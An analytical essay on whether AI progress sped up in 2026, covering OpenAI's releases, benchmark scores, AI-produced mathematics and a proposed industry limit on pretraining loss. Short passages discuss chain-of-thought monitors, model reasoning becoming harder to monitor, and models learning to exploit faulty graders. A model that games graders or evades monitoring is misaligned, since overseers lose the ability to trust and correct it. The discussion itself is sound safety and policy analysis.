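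Epoch AI suggests that some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to the danger of AI hacking. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because respondents misjudged what companies would publish. Respondents had good reasons to expect higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, because companies trained hard for it and reasoning models were well suited to it. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

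Forecasters made a much larger error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold, and many respondents had assumed it would triple at most. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

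Half the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI considers the group more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on Planned Obsolescence that her own answers followed a similar pattern, being somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Customers paid far more for these models than even an enthusiastic group had predicted, which is some evidence against the view that high benchmark scores hid a lack of useful progress. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, though, because it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt a product.

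### GPT-5 and the effect of a name

The clearest case of public disappointment came midway through the two years, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each improved greatly on the model before, so many people expected the same of GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the reactions in *GPT-5*. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the paper that people had expected something totally new. Dave Kasten, who advises on AI policy, said people in Washington who barely used AI were already asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

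OpenAI had encouraged these hopes with its publicity and then handled the launch badly. The system that was supposed to send each question to the right version of GPT-5 didn't work properly at first. Users also ran into limits and missed the friendlier GPT-4o. Many judged GPT-5 by its quick version, without trying the one that reasons at length.

OpenAI had also chosen not to make the biggest model it could. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company could have built another giant model but had too few chips to serve many of the people who would want to use it. OpenAI made GPT-5 cheaper to run instead, so users who took the number 5 to mean a much larger model were expecting a different product.

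The main reply to the critics was that they had measured progress from too late a date. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that models had improved more between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and o3 in April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those 12 months are the first half of the period that Pachocki called slow. Peter Gostev, another commentator, went back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do.

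Epoch AI's capability scores support the reply. GPT-5 scored 150, about 3 points above o3 (147.1) and 24 above GPT-4 (126.2). The gain over o3 took less than four months, a rate of about 9 points a year, close to the average of about 10 since GPT-4. GPT-5 looked like a small step mainly because it came so soon after o3, and it would have looked like a large one if OpenAI had not released o1 and o3.

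Publicity had already distorted expectations of o3. In another article, *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls that the results OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 were well beyond what people anticipated, but that the release months later seemed slow and underwhelming by comparison. The same model could therefore surprise an observer with fast progress in December and slow progress in April 2025.

GPT-5's reception is therefore poor evidence about the speed of progress. Still, its base model was barely better than GPT-4's at predicting text, so critics who had expected the new version number to mean a much stronger base model were right to be disappointed.

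### Slow in 2025, fast by the spring of 2026

By late summer 2025, progress over the two years had been slower than expected for people who thought more reinforcement learning would cause a sudden jump, and for users who had waited for GPT-5. People who extended existing trends had underestimated progress, and revenue forecasts had been far too low.

By the following spring, some of the first group had changed direction too. The AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later over the course of 2025. On 2 April 2026, three weeks before Pachocki's press call, it moved them earlier again, partly because of new time-horizon results. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the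 time-horizon forecast she had made in January for the whole year already looked clearly too low by early March.

Opinion also shifted among people who follow AI less closely. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. This forecast is about AI's long-term effect on society, so it is only indirect evidence that recent progress had surprised them.

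By the time Pachocki spoke, most forecasters who had checked their predictions were reporting that they had underestimated AI. His remark was much closer to the mood of August 2025. Predictions for the whole of 2026, such as those in the survey on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion that the AI Futures Project opened in January, can't be scored until the year is over.

People inside AI companies may have started from higher expectations. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical of this timeline. Someone who held Anthropic's view could have found progress slow even if every forecast in AI Digest's survey came true.

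### OpenAI's targets for automated research

OpenAI's leaders made their most specific prediction on a livestream in October 2025. Altman, appearing with Pachocki, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Pachocki added that the second system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

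OpenAI says it met the first target on time. Its *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the company's human researchers worked.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met its definition. The figures it published don't settle the question. Agent working time measures how much the company uses AI, and an agent can spend many hours on a failed task. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI gave no success rate for tasks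 lasting several days, which would show most directly whether it had met its definition.

Even so, OpenAI's expectations in late 2025 weren't far too high, since its leaders set a target date 11 months ahead and were satisfied when it came. If slow progress surprised Pachocki, he had probably formed his expectations well before October 2025.

### What Pachocki himself had expected

Pachocki described his earlier expectations in an interview for the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, dated 9 April 2026 and transcribed by The Transcript Desk. He said that when he and his colleagues saw the first results from reasoning models, they thought the world would probably change significantly "over the next two or three years". Those results came in mid-2023, so they expected the change between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In the same interview he said OpenAI was only now starting to deploy models that would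 transform the economy, which put progress towards the late end of what he had expected. But he was recalling his expectations in 2026, and nobody has published a forecast he wrote in 2023.

But he told *Nature* in May 2025 that AI had passed several milestones, including mathematical problem-solving, much faster than he expected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*. He also thought that AI might create software "almost autonomously" that year. Brockman and Dubois date the big improvement in AI coding to around December 2025, so his forecast came true late in the year, if at all.

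Two weeks before the press call, he told the podcast's host that the research intern was on track, that AI was beginning to make small discoveries "right on schedule", and that his timelines for highly capable models had shortened. It is odd that he expected these models sooner than before if progress had been surprisingly slow for two years.

The statements are easier to reconcile if Pachocki was thinking of base models when he made the remark. When the reasoning results came in, OpenAI had just finished GPT-4, and its pretraining loss had fallen by 0.073 in a year. Someone at the company who expected only half that pace from then on, since each further improvement is harder, would have predicted a loss of about 0.80 by April 2026. GPT-5.5's loss was 0.848, and OpenAI didn't release a model below 0.80 until September. Pachocki could have found reasoning models at least as good as he had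 hoped and still have been surprised by how long OpenAI took to build them on a much stronger base model.

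## What followed between April and December 2026

In the seven months after the press call, OpenAI released three more flagship models: GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Each had a clearly better base model than the last, so the long wait that seems to have surprised Pachocki was over. His forecasts were vaguely worded, so it is harder to say whether they came true.

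### What would have counted as failure

The Decoder took Pachocki's forecast to mean that AI development would pick up speed "in the coming months". September, when OpenAI's research intern was due, is therefore a reasonable end date for his short-term forecast. It would have failed if the models released by then had improved on GPT-5.5 by less than GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5.4. It would also have failed if OpenAI had built a much better base model that never became a lasting product, as happened with GPT-4.5.

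If the medium term runs to early 2028, when OpenAI's second research goal is due, events in 2026 could confirm that forecast early but could not refute it. The forecast would fail if AI's exam scores kept rising for two years but AI did little that people outside the industry had thought was still far off.

His statement that the pace would keep increasing is stricter. It is false if models improved after April only as fast as before, even if the models were impressive.

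### Four models on the same tests

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 much more on some tests than on others, according to the launch tables OpenAI published in April. The score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, rose from 73.3% to 85.0%, and the score on a test of finding particular items in texts of up to a million tokens rose from 36.6% to 74.0%. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, GPT-5.5 gained less than a point and stayed well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the score with tools rose only from 52.1% to 52.2%.

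Later launches are hard to compare with this one because OpenAI kept changing the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on one version of OSWorld in April and 47.5% on a newer version in July. Its score on the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath rose from 35.4% to 72.5% when OpenAI switched to version 2. Most of the difference between April's 35.4% and GPT-6 Astra's 98% therefore comes from the change of test.

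The scores below can be compared across each row. They come from the April tables, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What models have to do | GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 92.8% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
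| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 73.3% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| MRCR, longest texts | Find items in up to a million tokens | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Do long programming jobs | – | 67.0% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do long professional jobs in 55 fields | – | 46.9% | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Solve extremely hard maths problems | – | 72.5% | 83.0% | 97.6% |

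When scores are near the maximum, the share of errors a new model removes is more informative than the points it gains. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 removed 44% of GPT-5.4's errors, and GPT-6 Astra removed 67% of GPT-5.5's. On BrowseComp, the shares were 10% and 46%. GPT-6 Astra's improvement was also larger than GPT-5.5's on the other two tests that include GPT-5.4. The short-term forecast therefore meets the first condition above. But GPT-6 Astra came 19 weeks after GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 came only a month or two after GPT-5.4, so the larger improvement doesn't show that progress got faster.

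Some of these differences come from very few problems. The FrontierMath scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which GPT-6 Astra would have missed one and GPT-5.6 Sol seven.

### What outside testers found

OpenAI chose which of these results to publish, so tests by other groups are a useful check. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of AI models and combines many of the results into an Intelligence Index. GPT-5.5 scored 54.8 on the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9.

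OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, and Axios' launch-day headline was *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on the company's index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is higher here than in July because the index had changed slightly. The new model cost 75% more per task to run.

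The total was flat, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. GPT-6 Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam. When it didn't know the answer to a factual question, it guessed wrongly about half the time, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It got worse at a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, and slightly worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

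GPT-6 Astra's base model brought the largest single fall in loss since GPT-4, from 0.828 to 0.783. Gains in factual knowledge are to be expected from better pretraining. The declines on office work seem odd given that improvement, but they may come from post-training.

Epoch AI's index gives a better picture of the same model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI of 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and a record at the time. The model scored 170 on the mathematical benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index weighted toward mathematics will show a leap in September that one weighted toward office work will not.

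The biggest jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it got the last figure using a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write.

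Some of the leap therefore came from the software around the model. With its hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra reached 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning effort. OpenAI's footnotes mention the special setup only for GPT-6 Astra, so the fairer comparison is probably 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in eight weeks. In its best setup, the model also needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but not artificial general intelligence, partly because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear goals.

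GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a new version of the index and no higher on its index for coding agents. Claude Fable 5.2 still led overall. But the cost of a given level of ability fell steeply. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the 11-week-old GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

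The short-term forecast came true, and evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. A user who cared mainly about coding or office work might have noticed less improvement than they would have expected from the launch pages.

### Mathematics

The results that surprised people most in 2026 were in mathematics. When GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI reported that an internal version had helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains some orderly pattern. The proof was checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. It was a real contribution to a core area of mathematics, but specialists also produce results of this kind.

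In September, OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that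 a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

One result concerns matrix multiplication, a way of combining two square tables of numbers that underlies much of computing, including AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI showed that it is 2.25. In October, OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, which outside researchers have since proved independently. On 24 November, it published a proof that no method can do better. With the new method, doubling the number of rows in very large tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook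 method.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with a model the company had not yet released. The proof is written in Lean, and news of it came out on 20 November.

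Pachocki linked the mathematics to pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so he probably meant its base model, and the October manuscripts may have come from an early version of it. If so, the mathematics came from the same fall in loss that had begun shortly before he spoke in April, and he had good reason to expect something like it.

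But mathematical ability does not suddenly appear at a loss of 0.76. The internal version of GPT-5.5 that worked on Ramsey numbers presumably had the same base model as GPT-5.5 itself, with a loss of 0.848, and GPT-6 Astra improved the prime-gap bound with a loss of 0.783. Mathematical ability also depends heavily on reinforcement learning, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed. Anthropic measures loss on different text, so nobody can place the model behind the Riemann proof on OpenAI's scale.

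In mathematics, the medium-term forecast has already come true, since settling a question that had been open for 167 years can fairly be called "extremely significant". Two rival companies produced the results, so they don't depend on one company's methods. But Pachocki was talking about AI capabilities in general, and progress in the rest of 2026 was more uneven.

### Paid work, forecasting and finished software

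*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to everyday work, measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

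That is a large rise in 13 months. OpenAI accounts for only part of it, and GPT-6 Astra still fell short of the professional on about four in five projects.

Most of the rise in the best agent's success rate would fall after April 2026 even if the pace had never changed. When a success rate starts near zero, steady progress looks slow at first and then fast, so the odds (successes divided by failures) are a better measure of pace. The best agent's odds rose about 27-fold, from about 1/39 to about 7/10. If they had grown at a constant rate throughout, its success rate would have been about 11% when Pachocki spoke and would have risen another 30 points afterwards, to 41%.

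In forecasting, by contrast, the gap between AI and professionals has narrowed sharply. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of its ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but about 20 points a year before that.

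The bots therefore caught up during the two years that Pachocki called slow. They could have pulled ahead over the summer but didn't. This is only one season, and there is a limit to how accurately anyone can answer many questions about the future, but the result doesn't support the idea that progress sped up after April.

Companies use AI most in software, where it has increased coding activity more than finished products. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either.

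A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 77% as long as before, so releases go up by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. For a larger increase, AI has to speed up the other work too, or companies have to reorganise it.

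Reviewing is a large part of that other work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Someone still had to review the changes to identify the acceptable ones. Newer models may do better, but a higher score on automatic tests doesn't translate directly into more usable work.

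Naam makes a similar point with the internal data that OpenAI published on 18 November. The length of research tasks that the company's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extending METR's trend would imply. Over the same period, the company's models went from GPT-5.5 to the unreleased model behind the October manuscripts.

These findings are consistent with the results in mathematics. An open problem in mathematics has a precise statement and a proof is finished once it is correct, whereas a software release or a freelance job depends on what a client wants, which the client may not have written down. The medium-term forecast will look much weaker if, by the start of 2028, the remarkable results are still mostly in fields where a computer can check the work.

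### Whether the pace kept increasing

Agents' Last Exam is the best available check on OpenAI's releases, because the company has reported results on it for all four models from GPT-5.5 onwards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts the newer model at about 64.5%.

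| Step | Weeks between releases | Gain in points | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

The pace is steady, or nearly so. In the last step, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the cost of doing the work also fell by more than two-thirds, which a table of scores doesn't show.

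The broader indices show the same pattern. Neither the ECI nor METR's index had shown a break from trend in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is not a break either. It is about four points above GPT-5.5 Pro and seven above the standard GPT-5.5, while the existing trend of 14 points a year would have added about five between those releases.

The year included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet shows no acceleration. This is possible because striking results can appear suddenly while ability rises at a constant speed. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems, it should solve about four. If its ECI then rises by 14 points a year, as the best scores have done, and success on these problems responds to ability as steeply as on ARC-AGI, the odds of solving each one grow about 19-fold a year.

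| Year | Chance of solving each problem | Problems solved out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 74 |
| 4 | 26% | 1,053 |

These numbers are invented, and real problems vary far more in difficulty, so the actual rise would take longer. In this example, the model's ability rises by the same amount every year, but an observer would see nothing in the first year, a minor novelty in the second and a dramatic change by the fourth.

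The number of problems solved also depends on how many are attempted. OpenAI tried about 4,000, and a company that tries ten times as many will solve more with the same model. A single batch of problems gives only a success rate. Measuring the pace of progress would take two batches, one with an older model and one with a newer model, and telling whether that pace is rising would take a third.

Counting discoveries over many years, including the years before AI could help, provides a baseline that a list of famous proofs lacks. Cunningham and Rush (2026) took this approach in METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. But they published on 14 August, before GPT-6 Astra, the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof, so their data can't show whether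 the autumn was exceptional.

As of early December, Pachocki was right about the pace of pretraining, where OpenAI's loss kept falling quickly, but broad tests of finished models don't yet support his view. He may well be right about mathematics, and OpenAI could easily check by giving the same 4,000 problems to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it still has.

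## Pachocki's forecast for 2027, and whether AI is speeding up AI research

Pachocki's April forecasts gave no dates or units. Seven months later, he included some of each in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" once pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

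A pretraining advancement is anything that produces a better base model from the same computing power, such as a new network design or a better way of choosing training text. Pachocki wrote of a "similar" avalanche, presumably similar to the one in mathematics that autumn. Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries, so whether the forecast comes true depends partly on how good AI is at AI research.

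The word "conceivably" makes the 2027 forecast weak, so an uneventful year would not refute it. The forecast about loss is firmer because OpenAI can measure when it reaches the predicted loss.

### A loss of 0.68 to 0.70

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. The table shows when OpenAI's released models would reach the window at three rates. The fastest is the rate Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, and the slowest is the one they measured before that. The middle rate assumes that the training behind the 2026 releases was spread over 18 months.

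| Fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.085 | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

OpenAI also has an internal model at 0.732, nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.70. So the company could reach the window in 2027 without any avalanche, just by continuing to improve as it did in 2026.

What would happen in that window is much less clear. Nothing special happens to a model at the middle of the window, a loss of 0.693, where the typical probability of the right token is 50%. Pachocki seems to be extending a past pattern. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), he associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

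He matched these abilities to losses after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection the day the chart came out, in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. He wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The recent record also suggests that the next drop in loss may bring more modest gains. The loss has to fall by another 0.06 to 0.08 to reach the window. When it fell by 0.06 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the ECI rose by only seven or eight points, about what half a year of the existing trend would have added. "Transformative" may still prove right for particular fields, as it did for mathematics, but the loss alone isn't enough to predict which ones.

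### A limit that companies agree not to cross

Pachocki doesn't want companies to reach the window as fast as they can. In September he argued that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. His November essay proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to train past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Then they could move to the next limit.

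Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes what the milestone might involve. Companies would need better tools for monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a reasoning model's written working for signs that it plans to cheat or deceive. Companies would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

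The condition may be getting harder to meet. 虎嗅网 reports that some of the Astra models' written reasoning has become harder to monitor. A limit tied to monitoring would then last longer than one tied to a date, which is presumably the intent, but the companies would also find it harder to keep their promise.

A limit on loss has one clear advantage over the more familiar limit on computing power. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could therefore obey a limit on computing power and keep building better models. A limit on loss would make that harder, because better pretraining methods lower the loss whether or not they use more chips.

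Pachocki himself lists four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises: losses are hard to compare between companies, a loss value doesn't correspond to any particular danger, advances outside pretraining don't count, and nobody knows the minimum loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic agrees with the aim. He writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as the limit.

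**Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.** oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A limit on loss can also stop the wrong model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that a falling limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, before the more capable o3.

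**Companies can manipulate it.** A company could deliberately make the loss look worse, without making the model any weaker, by changing its training or the format of the test. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues add that an honest company might also raise difficult cases, for example by training its models to predict several tokens at once. They suggest that auditors could read the training code and then briefly retrain the model to check for hidden abilities.

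**It could push companies towards a riskier method.** If only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with their own graders. If a grader is faulty, a model can score well by exploiting it, and so learn to exploit graders. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

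The history of OpenAI's models supports his first point and makes his third plausible. From 2024 to 2025 the company's pretraining did not advance, and its progress came from reinforcement learning. No limit was in place at the time, so this shows what a company can achieve under one. Kaplan's evidence on manipulation is weaker, because no company has yet had a reason to raise its loss.

He proposes that companies also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网科技 reports that he wants to combine these measures with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

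These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is, but harder to agree on. OpenAI can calculate a loss by running a program on a fixed text. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there, and its estimate still had a wide range. oaoage says that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, which would at least let them compare methods.

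Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept most of the criticisms but would still like companies to adopt the limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. They worry most about overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, and a company could apply them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit rose. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. OpenAI's steep curve in 2026 may be an example of overhang, if a backlog of unused research explains part of it.

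They also think it plausible that more post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways to improve AI despite the limit. The value of a limit on loss and the forecast of an avalanche both depend heavily on whether that is possible.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better methods. Researchers find these methods by coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI does some of this work, the company finds them sooner. Its next model is then better or arrives earlier, and can do a larger share of the work on the model after that.

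Each improvement in this loop makes research faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is larger. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the first improvement takes 12 months in every row.

| Each improvement makes research | It makes the next improvement | Months for each of five improvements | Total |
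|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.2 times as hard | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as hard | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | 98 |

In the first row, progress keeps accelerating. If the pattern never changed, infinitely many improvements would fit into 60 months, so some limit not included in the table must eventually slow progress. The middle row may be the most useful for understanding 2026. Research gets faster with every step, and people inside the company would notice this, yet improvements arrive at a constant rate. Progress on the ECI could therefore follow a straight line even with very heavy use of AI in research.

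Ideas do get harder to find in other fields. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because the industry kept adding researchers.

The supply of chips is another constraint, because experiments need them. A researcher with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips has to leave most of them untested, or test them on models so small that the results may not carry over to large ones. Large training runs also take time. Suppose a new model takes four months of pretraining and four months of other work. If AI makes the other work ten times as fast, the total drops from 8 months to 4.4, which is only 1.8 times as fast. To go much faster, the company would have to shorten the pretraining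 run.

Cotra uses constraints like these to work backwards from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled. If better methods account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two thirds, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Since some of the speed-up may have other causes, she uses a range of two to three.

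Next, she assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. In her simple formula, progress on methods is then proportional to the square root of each, so tripling progress through work alone requires nine times as much work. Her range of two to three becomes four to nine. She raises this to about ten because Anthropic has already been moving fast for some months and has used up easier ideas.

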